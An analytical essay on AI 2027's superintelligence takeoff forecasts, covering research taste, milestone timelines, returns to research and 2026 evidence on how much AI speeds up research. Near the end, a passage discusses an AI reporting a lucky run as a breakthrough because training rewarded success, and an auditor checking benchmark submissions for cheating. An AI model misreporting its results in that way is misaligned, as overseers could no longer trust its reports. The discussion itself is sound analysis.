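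They then apply Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. A pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for days will probably be there for a few more days, while the Great Pyramid will probably last for more millennia. They use what they call a hand-wavy version of this principle to suggest that the limit of human ability may be about as far above the greatest geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers. They suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would produce a person with perhaps ten times the taste of today's best researcher, which is roughly an SIAR.

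Their lognormal assumption gives a smaller number. The best of 1,000 people is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the best of a million 4.8, and the best of a billion 6. If 3.1 standard deviations correspond to a factor of 3.25, then a thousand Earths, each with a company of 1,000 researchers, would produce someone 1.9 times as good as today's best. A million Earths would produce someone three times as good. The distribution would need a heavier tail than a lognormal one for a million Earths to produce someone ten times as good.

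The analogy with Lindy's law is also weak. The law works for leaves and pyramids because we usually come across them at an arbitrary point in their existence, but the best human's skill isn't an arbitrary point on the way to a maximum. For example, any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best players are exactly at the ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are confident only that the ceiling probably isn't at the last point anyone has measured. This is plausible, but it would also be true if the ceiling were only 20% above that point.

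Their better argument is that people are a tiny sample of possible minds. An AI's designers can change its size, its architecture and the way it learns, while human brains are all much alike and have known inefficiencies. Some of these inefficiencies shouldn't count here, such as slow neurons, since the definition of an SIAR includes speed separately. Limited memory does count, because no person can remember every experiment a company has run.

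A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* listed three ways for an AI to acquire better taste: seeing far more experiments, learning more from each one, or starting with weak taste and reasoning for longer. The commenter expected reasoning to have steeply diminishing returns, but thought an AI might learn a lot from old research logs and interviews with researchers. These sources would give it the combined experience of the staff, which no individual has.

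Kokotajlo and Lifland say they can't tell how far this goes. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. Other modellers can't tell either. Epoch AI's *GATE* by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while an earlier model by Tom Davidson allows a trillionfold increase.

### The same data with a ceiling

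Shockley's own data fit a distribution with a ceiling. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) re-examined records from laboratories such as Los Alamos, where 161 people published 258 papers in four years and more than a third published nothing. Zener modelled productivity as the product of three abilities, each spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and suggested they were curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. The resulting curve fitted the records closely. Each ability's maximum is twice its average, so in this model nobody can publish more than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the average number of papers.

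In this model, the best of 161 people is about ten times as productive as the median. An SIAR would have to be a hundred times as productive as the best person, but she is at about 70% of the maximum, so nobody could be more than about 44% more productive than she is. Shockley's records are therefore compatible both with there being no limit on productivity and with a limit not far above the best researcher.

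The two curves differ near the top. With Zener's ceiling, the 90th percentile is 4.8 times the median, but the best person is only 2.1 times the 90th percentile. In a lognormal curve with the same tenfold gap between the median and the best person, both ratios are slightly more than 3. The gaps among AI researchers don't appear to shrink near the top, which is some evidence against such a ceiling. But that observation rests mainly on impressions, including those of the 12 people whose answers AI Futures Project compared with a lognormal curve, so the evidence is thin. A higher ceiling would also be harder to detect, because Zener's curve approaches the lognormal one as the number of abilities grows.

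There are other candidates besides these two. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort distributions of individual output into four types and link each type to a different underlying process. One type has an exponential tail, which thins out faster than a lognormal one. In a simple exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 people is also ten times as good as the median. An SIAR would again have to be 100 times as good as the best person under the 2025 definition, but only about seven times as good under the newer one, which is based on how rare a person of that skill would be.

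Even if the lognormal curve fit perfectly, it would describe only people. The distribution of human running speeds has an upper end, but we can't use it to predict how fast a car can go. Similarly, neither Zener's ceiling nor the lognormal curve shows whether an SIAR is possible.

### How much better choices can get

A more direct approach is to compare success rates over a fixed number of experiments. Suppose one in 20 of the median researcher's experiments leads to an improvement. The best researcher, with 3.25 times the taste, succeeds about one time in six. An AI that never chose a bad experiment would be only about six times better than the best researcher. For an AI to be 1,000 times better just by avoiding failures, the human it was compared with would have to fail at least 99.9% of the time.

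Most of the claimed headroom must therefore come from experiments that succeed on a much larger scale. The physics data allow a rough estimate of how much foresight might help. If an AI could predict p, the part that looks like luck, and pick the best of 100 possible papers, it would get about 11 times the citations of a typical choice. If it could predict only half of the variance in p, it would get about 5.5 times as many. To get 1,000 times as many, it would have to predict p perfectly and choose from more than two trillion possible papers.

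We don't know how much of p anyone could foresee. Ibrahim and Zaki point to experiments with cultural markets in which the size of a hit was unpredictable even when quality was the same, because people's choices influenced one another. No amount of taste would help predict those hits. But a training method's success depends on how models learn, so a better theory of learning might predict results that now look random. An AI with such a theory could also propose experiments that no person would have considered.

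These limits still allow a tenfold lead over the best human, which could come from several moderate improvements in having ideas, choosing among them and interpreting results. A thousandfold lead would require a kind of insight into AI training that no human researcher has shown. Lifland told AXRP that taste must eventually have a limit.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

Kokotajlo and Lifland's most concrete example of skill beyond the human range is chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still never be as good as the best chess programs. If this is right, the question of how many times faster AI is than people may have no finite answer. They make the same point about research, where AIs might eventually make discoveries that humans never could.

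Chess ability is measured by Elo rating, and a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A typical grandmaster is rated around 2,500, about 380 points below Carlsen's peak of 2,882, the highest any person has reached. An AI ahead of Carlsen by twice that gap would need a rating of about 3,650. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists, although those ratings come mainly from games between programs and aren't exactly comparable with human ones. The programs' lead over Carlsen is therefore roughly the lead an SIAR would need over the best researcher.

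The result depends on using grandmasters as the comparison group. Carlsen's lead over a club player rated 1,600 is 1,282 points, and an AI ahead of him by twice that would need a rating of about 5,450, which no chess program is close to reaching. AI 2027 uses this wider kind of comparison in its definition of ASI, with the median of a whole profession.

In Go, AI also moved quickly past the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100 games to none and eventually reached a rating about 1,400 points higher. Yet in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found using another program. A rating reflects results against the usual opponents, so a program's rating can be far above the human range while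 one of its bottleneck capabilities remains below that range.

Ratings are also a poor guide to the value of research. A 700-point lead means scoring about 98% against an opponent, but it doesn't measure how much better each move is. A player who is slightly better on every move can win almost every game. Research has no opponent to exploit small mistakes, and a slightly better experiment usually brings a slightly better result.

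Mathematics is closer to research, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results rule out a ceiling exactly at the level of the best humans, at least for finding proofs. They don't show how far above that level the AI systems are. If an AI takes a week to find a proof that people had failed to find for 50 years, that doesn't make it 2,600 times better, because the people weren't working on it the whole time and the AI may have made thousands of attempts at once. Computers can also check a finished proof easily, so an AI can make up for mediocre judgement by making many attempts. The same is true of fixing bugs, but not of choosing research directions that each take a month to test.

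## How long it takes to get from one level to the next

Even if it is possible to build an AI ten times better than the best human at choosing experiments, a forecaster still has to estimate how much research that would take. AI 2027 measures this research in human-only time, the years people would need without AI help or more chips. Most of its figures are based on a single estimate that people would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

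### From SC to SAR

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the four years by listing what the first superhuman coder might lack and guessing how long people would take to add it.

| What the first SC lacks | Chance | Human-only time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years | – |
| Training environments for the missing skills | 25% | 2 years | 1 to 4 |
| Training environments that need much more computing power | 30% | 5 years | 2 to 15 |
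| A scientific advance | 30% | 5 years | 2 to 15 |

The first row allows that great engineers and great scientists may differ mostly in what they know. Both have to make plans and notice when they are stuck, and an AI that picked up these habits from coding might have little left to learn.

A training environment is a set of tasks on which an AI practises and receives scores. In a training environment for research, the AI might manage a team of coding AIs, replicate a paper, or predict an experiment's result. Scoring is the hard part, because nobody has an answer key for good research. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that an SC must already have learned some tasks without one, such as writing secure code that does what the lead scientist intended. The same methods might work for research with small changes.

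In the third row, the practice tasks are too large for the company to run on the chips it has. They might be research projects on which teams of AIs work for years of subjective time. With a fixed supply of chips, people would first have to make the training algorithms more efficient.

The fourth row covers flaws in the way the AI learns. For instance, research may require learning from very few examples, while coding doesn't. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take years but not decades to solve, and point to the progress of game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later program that needed much less data. One field where people overcame the obstacles is thin evidence. Their other argument is better. The forecast assumes that SC arrives in March 2027, and most problems serious enough to block an SAR that year would have blocked the SC too. But this means the four-year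 estimate assumes that coding turned out to be easy, so it is much less informative about a company that struggles until 2032 to get its first SC.

The last three rows combined have a median of a little under 4 years and a 10% chance of exceeding about 12 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland simplified this to a median of 4 years with an interval from 1.5 to 10, though the upper end is 20 in a later passage of the forecast.

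### From SAR to SIAR

An SAR already matches the best human researcher, so it has no human research skills left to acquire. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore extrapolate from earlier progress. They imagine an automated median researcher, an AI as good as the company's median employee. An SAR is one median-to-best gap above this AI, and an SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR.

One assumption is that every doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the AI's ability by the same factor. Crossing two gaps of equal size therefore takes twice as many doublings as crossing one. But returns diminish, because each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so crossing both gaps usually takes far more than twice as many years.

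Suppose people have done 10 years' worth of research, at the pace of 2025, when the automated median researcher arrives, and need another *a* years to reach SAR. The stock of research has then grown by a factor of (10 + a) ÷ 10. To reach SIAR, it has to grow by that factor twice more:

(10 + a) × ((10 + a) ÷ 10)² = (10 + a)³ ÷ 100

Subtracting the research already done leaves the length of the step:

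SAR to SIAR = (10 + a)³ ÷ 100 − (10 + a)

The central guess for *a* is 5 years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25. It consists of the four years from SC to SAR plus a little for the time between the automated median researcher and SC. (Kokotajlo and Lifland convert up to three calendar months at a multiplier of 5 into as much as three human-only years, when it should be 15 months, but correcting this would barely change the total.)

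| Median researcher to SAR (a) | Stock at SAR | Stock at SIAR | SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 13.3 | 2.3 years |
| 5 years | 15 | 33.75 | 19 years |
| 10 years | 20 | 80 | 60 years |
| 25 years | 35 | 429 | 394 years |

The published forecast is 19 years, with an interval from 2.3 to 380 years. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about *a*. The formula extrapolates from a guess about ordinary researchers, so it adds no information about superintelligent ones.

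It also assumes a starting stock of exactly 10 years, which was a quick estimate. When *a* is 5, the next step would take 30 years if the stock were 5 years, and 14 if it were 20. Even with an enormous stock, the next step would take at least 10 years, or twice *a*, because returns would practically have stopped diminishing.

### From SIAR to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how many SAR-to-SIAR steps the last step is equivalent to. They started from 1.25, the total for extending the AI's lead to the whole field and then to every other task. One of the forecasters explained in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that they raised this to 1.5 because they expected research to yield less by then. Their 80% interval is 0.3 to 7.5.

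In the central case, going from SAR to SIAR multiplies the stock of research by 2.25, from 15 to 33.75 years. One and a half such steps multiply it by about 3.4:

33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75 ≈ 80 years

The published median is 95 years, and the interval extends to a million years, because the simulation varies all the inputs at once. With 7.5 steps instead of 1.5, the answer rises from 80 years to about 15,000. If *a* is also 25, it rises to more than 60 billion years. That number comes from raising one uncertain guess to the power of another, and nobody identified a problem that would take people that long.

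### From human-only years to calendar years

The progress multiplier rises exponentially during each step of the simulation. If it rises from m to n, then

calendar time = human-only time × (1 ÷ m − 1 ÷ n) ÷ ln(n ÷ m)

With AI 2027's multipliers, this means dividing the human-only time by about 10 from SC to SAR, 64 from SAR to SIAR, and 594 from SIAR to ASI. These divisors reproduce the published calendar times for the last two steps.

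The same division turns the 380 years at the top of the SAR-to-SIAR interval into about 6 calendar years. The forecast gives 56 years, but that doesn't fit its statement that SIAR has a 90% chance of arriving by 2034. The intended number was probably 5.6.

The calendar times are very sensitive to the early guess. Under the formulas, ASI comes about five months after SAR if *a* is 5 years, nearly two years after if it is 10, and about 36 years after if it is 25. All three values of *a* lie within the forecasters' 80% interval.

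### Guesses built on guesses

Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecast chains together many intuitive guesses, mostly without a second method to check them. Each guess depends on the previous ones, so we should trust the final result much less than any single step. The formulas make the problem worse than Newman described, because the same number, *a*, determines both of the later steps. An error in *a* therefore shifts both in the same direction, whereas errors in independent guesses would partly cancel.

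Newman also thought the forecast was too short, citing Hofstadter's law (things always take longer than you expect, even when you account for the law). One of the forecasters called this a reasonable criticism of anything resembling a plan and thought the team probably had a bias to correct for. Another gave it little weight because their own median for AGI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 over three years, so allowing for extra delays in the earlier forecast would have made it worse. Ryan Greenblatt answered that unexpected delays would slow unaided humans as well as AIs, and that the human-only times were already quite long.

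Greenblatt thought these times were somewhat too long and the multipliers too high. The two objections partly cancel, because halving both the years people need and the speedup from AI would leave the calendar time unchanged. On balance, Greenblatt still saw a substantial chance of a much slower takeoff.

Three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, also expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take less human-only time but more calendar time than in the main forecast. Their median estimates were 11.5 human-only years instead of 19, and one calendar year instead of 0.3. Dividing the first median by the second gives an average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 in the main forecast. For SC to SAR, four FutureSearch forecasters gave 0.55 calendar years, also longer than the main forecast's 0.3.

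Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, gave FutureSearch's reasons for expecting delays. Experiments can take weeks or months, and researchers need to know a lot about their organization and colleagues. They also doubted that many companies would devote most of their resources to internal AI use when they could pursue revenue, and said a slower takeoff would give governments more time to intervene. The last two reasons are unrelated to the difficulty of the research. Even if the estimate of human-only time were accurate, a company could take longer because it was busy with something else.

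FutureSearch disagreed more about the road to the first SC, which it expected in 2033. Lifland's median at the time was 2030. In a post on LessWrong, Schwarz broke down the disagreement over what an AI would still lack once it could do well-specified, eight-hour coding tasks:

| Remaining gap | FutureSearch | AI 2027's forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 | 11 months | 3 months |
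| Working from a vague description, without tests to check the code | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Running parallel projects, cheaply and fast enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

The second row matters for the later milestones too. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, people will need about that long to produce examples of it or check an AI's attempts, so it is hard to see how they could train an AI for it much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that somebody will have solved this problem for coding by the time SC arrives, and that the solution will probably carry over to research. If coding AIs are instead trained using only tests that a computer can run, research will need a new solution, and the 2-year row in the first table becomes less likely.

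### How fast returns diminish

Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the growing difficulty of research with a number, r, which is how many times an AI's ability doubles each time the total stock of research doubles. In their central case, the stock grows from 10 to 15 years of research, or 0.58 doublings. They assume ability grows fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so r is 2.3 ÷ 0.58, or about 4. If the same gain takes 10 years of research instead of 5, the stock doubles and r is 2.3.

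The value of r decides whether AIs that do all the research speed up or slow down. For ability to double, the stock of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AIs now work twice as fast. The ratio between one doubling time and the previous one, called b, is

b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but AIs that are twice as fast finish it in 71% of the time. When r is 1, the extra speed offsets the extra work, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

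| r | b | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 2.7 years |
| 1.56 | 0.78 | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 26 years |

According to AI Futures Project, the AI 2027 model used the first two values of r at different points. If b stayed at 0.64, even an endless series of doublings would take less than three years, though in reality the AIs would reach some limit first.

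Tom Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Progress would still accelerate with either value, but more slowly. With an r of 2 and the same fivefold gap, AI 2027's formula gives about 90 human-only years for the step from SAR to SIAR. With an r of 1.2, it gives about 520.

The dispute is mainly over how to measure progress in algorithms. Davidson's estimates are based largely on how much less computing power the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to consider how much more computing power the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025. That amount could be enormous, or infinite if the older algorithms could never match the newer AI. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little.

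Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that looking only at old abilities misses something, because Davidson's measure can give the same result for a method that achieves old abilities with less computing power and a method that makes new ones possible. But nobody can train a 2015 algorithm with a trillion times more computing power to check, and they didn't measure their r of 4. They calculated it from the guess that *a* is 5 years, so it can't support that guess. They also report an argument by Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI that r is near or below 1 once we count the need for experiments and data, or soon falls to that level. In that case, AIs could make software less than ten times more efficient before the acceleration ended.

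### What replaced the human-only times

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 links research taste to effective compute, instead of estimating how many years people would need between milestones. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if better algorithms let a company get twice as much out of the same chips. In the model, AIs gain a certain number of standard deviations of taste for a given increase in effective compute, and they reach SAR and SIAR when their taste is good enough.

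AI Futures Project estimated the rate from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures. The ratio b then depends on how much better the top researcher's taste is than the median's, how quickly AIs gain taste, and how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The group's formula for the median case implies that doubling effective compute improves taste by about 19%, but taste would have to improve by about 24% to keep up with the growing difficulty.

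In the median case, b is about 1.2, so better taste alone would not produce a runaway acceleration. The uncertainty is wide, with b below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The group thinks most of the change from AI 2027 comes from the rate at which AIs gain taste, because the 2025 forecast had already explicitly estimated the gap between researchers.

A b of 1.2 leaves out better coding and the growth in computing power, both of which the full model includes, so it doesn't mean that takeoff takes decades. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy.

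In a separate estimate for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the same rate at about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored around one standard deviation higher on exams for people. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 models were each about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and at a mathematics contest. Rough comparisons with human brain size and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggested faster rates, of two or more standard deviations per tenfold increase.

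If the gap between median and best researchers is as large as Greenblatt estimates, an SIAR is 6 standard deviations above a company's best researchers. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching that level takes a 100,000-fold increase. The median numbers in the AI Futures Model imply about 40,000-fold, which is close given how rough both estimates are. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Lifland commented on a draft of Greenblatt's. Greenblatt puts the present pace at 15-fold a year, including new chips, so a 100,000-fold increase would take a little over four years. He expects a millionfold increase in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible.

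Both methods assume that research taste improves about as fast as the abilities people have tested. Newman pointed out that tasks that are easy to test are probably also easy to train AIs on, so we mostly measure AIs on what they do best. Research taste is harder to test because there is no answer key for choosing a research direction. If taste lags behind exam scores, progress will be slower than both methods estimate.

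A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the model's announcement, made a more basic objection: an AI's taste can't simply rise with effective compute, because it also depends on how many experiments the company can run and how much the AI learns from each. The commenter described taste as a feel for which experiments will be informative, which researchers can acquire only from the results of earlier experiments. In the commenter's view, taste also goes out of date, since a researcher who knows what works on small models may have poor instincts about models a thousand times larger. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a good start, but it would then need a steady supply of new results.

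### Later starts and the last few tasks

AI 2027's human-only times assume a fixed supply of chips. In the AI Futures Model the supply grows, so the time between two milestones also depends on when the first one arrives. One of the model's developers tested this in the same discussion by delaying the automated coder in two different ways. It arrived in January 2040 in one run and December 2039 in the other, and ASI followed four years and two months later in both. In a commenter's run with an earlier start, the takeoff lasted 2.7 years. The developer attributed the difference to computing power growing more slowly by 2040. Kokotajlo is not sure the model is right about this, since a company that starts late would also have a vast number of chips by then.

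*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 and replaces the milestones with the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. That share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times more. At the model's starting rates, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so the move from 50% to 99% would take roughly three to seven and a half years without further acceleration.

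The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the end. Cutting the work left for people from 1% to 0.1% takes another 30- to 16,000-fold increase. In this model, most of the wait is for the tasks that are hardest for AI. METR's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it covers the time to an SAR but not the later steps. Better-than-human taste could make those later steps faster than anything in METR's simulations.

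### The changes of August 2026

When Lifland raised the estimate of the top researcher's advantage in August 2026, the rate at which AIs gain taste also rose, from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo and Halstead used higher rates. These small differences matter because b is close to 1. The last column of the table is a rough calculation with everything else held at Lifland's December medians.

| Forecaster | Rate of gaining taste | Top researcher's taste compared with the median's | Implied b |
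|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

The three forecasters agree closely on how much better the best researchers are, but disagree on whether that produces an intelligence explosion. On their own, improvements in taste still slow down slightly with Lifland's numbers, but speed up with Kokotajlo's or Halstead's.

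The other change makes takeoff slower. Earlier versions of the model let a new algorithm improve the company's AI as soon as someone discovered it. The August version requires the company to train an AI with the algorithm first, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead suspected that the model still leaves out other steps that must happen one after another, and set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report with a related argument, that limits on how much work can happen in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI research is automated.

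AI 2027 largely avoids the training delay by having its fictional company keep improving the same model instead of starting again. Its median time from SIAR to ASI is 0.16 years, or about 58 days. If the company had to spend three weeks training a new model each time it wanted to use its latest discoveries, it could train only two in that time.

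## Which capability limits AI research in 2026

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess which research skill AI would acquire last. By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators had tested AI on several research skills, and METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up a whole company.

### Coding

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their work, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4 times. In August, Lifland and colleagues compared this with two lower figures. A METR study of software developers, published in February, had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 times for all the labour that goes into AI research.

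The figures of 4 and 1.7 may be compatible, because they cover different work. If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes that half four times faster, Amdahl's law gives

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6

METR thought its own range was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An earlier METR trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Developers who rely on AI all day have good reason to refuse those terms, and the average is lower without them.

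The earlier trial is also a reason to doubt the staff survey. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in early 2025 and thought that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time it saves them. METR (2026) concluded in May that a previous survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

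People can also save time on work that isn't worth much. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to build a chart tool that would have taken a researcher eight hours. That is a 48-fold speedup, but she wouldn't have bothered to build the tool without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of AI users.

Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate the uplift for researchers. Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and got an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. This may still be too high, because AI code may be wordier and researchers may write some of it for fun (METR, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

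Anthropic estimated that the uplift to its research and development as a whole was well below a factor of 2. That doesn't contradict Kwa, because research also needs chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, multiplying labour by 2.5 makes progress only about 1.7 times faster.

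By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much higher productivity gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

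| Estimate | Date | Uplift | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR study of developers | February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 | Too low, because keen AI users stayed away |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | 4 | Too high, because people overestimate |
| Kwa, from code output | July 2026 | 2.33 to 2.66 | Too high if much of the new code is of little value |
| Greenblatt, all research labour | By August 2026 | 1.7 | One person's judgement |
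| Anthropic Slack polls | October 2026 | About 12 | Too high, for the same reason as the survey |

The disagreement over current uplift affects forecasts less than the table might suggest. In a simple model by Lifland and colleagues, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give May 2028. Starting from the survey's 4 gives about September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives about May 2029. An error in the doubling time matters just as much. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from the staff surveys, Kokotajlo's date would come about six months sooner.

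The average answer from staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may have exaggerated all along, but exaggeration can explain the rise only if they exaggerated more over time.

### Designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, P-Zero Research gave each model a research problem, such as one on curating training data, and a single H100 AI chip. A fixed coding agent ran the model's experiments on the chip. Each model continued until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

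P-Zero recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then attempted the eight tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If a model reaches the expert's score in 20 hours of chip time and the expert needed 40, the model has a compute multiplier of 2, meaning its taste is worth as much as doubling the chip's speed.

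Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before then.

The models' final scores, measured relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration in 2026. The two trends differ because a model that matches the expert after 10 hours gets a multiplier of 4 even if it barely improves in the remaining 30. AI has become much faster at matching an expert's result, but its lead in the quality of the final result is growing slowly. A superintelligent AI researcher would have to find things that experts don't find at all, so the slower trend may be the better guide to that milestone.

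A speculative calculation puts Opus 5.5's taste not far below that of a leading company's top researcher on AI Futures Project's scale. P-Zero had an average of three experts per task, and the best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. If these experts resemble a leading company's staff, and the top researcher there has four times the median researcher's taste, the best of three has about 1.5 times the median. Multiplying by 2.3 would give Opus 5.5 about 3.4 times the median.

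That is almost certainly too generous. P-Zero chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and gave the models the problem to solve. A lead scientist has to decide which problem should use a company's chips for months. When the forecasters fitted their model to METR's findings in November, AI's research taste in September only matched the median researcher's in the median simulation. P-Zero also put its own trend directly into the AI Futures Model, a step it called naive. The chance that improvements in taste alone produce a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

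### Judgement without an answer key

AI does worse when nobody can score the result automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It uses 92 pairs, all ones on which experienced researchers had strong and fairly consistent opinions. Human researchers agree with the answers counted as correct about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing.

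With so few pairs, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The answers are also human opinions, so an AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. But a model that scores so close to chance is unlikely to have better judgement than they do. The contrast with *TasteVal* probably comes from feedback. An AI that can run an experiment every few hours learns which of its ideas were bad, whereas one that reads two proposals has to judge them without seeing any results.

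Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project has suggested that epistemics and alignment may be the bottleneck. Epistemics means how well an AI forms accurate beliefs, and alignment means whether it is trying to do what the company wants. For example, an AI might report a lucky run as a breakthrough because it misread the statistics, or because training rewarded it for reporting success. In both cases people have to check its work, and the amount they can check is limited.

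Some evidence from easy-to-check tasks goes against this. P-Zero used an AI auditor to look for cheating, confirmed the auditor's findings by hand, and found no cheating in the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. These tasks had fixed rules and a hidden test set. Cheating is much harder to detect in open-ended research, where a misleading summary may break no rule.

Judgement on open-ended problems currently looks like the weakest of the skills people have tested. AI gives a large and growing boost to coding, and it can match experts at short experiments with clear scores. But the evidence of weak judgement comes mainly from one small test on safety proposals, and nobody has yet tested whether AI can set a good research direction for a year.

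### Anthropic's progress as a whole

A company can leave the tasks its AI does poorly to people, so measuring skills separately doesn't show how fast research is progressing. METR therefore tried to measure the overall pace of research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied training data, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

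METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

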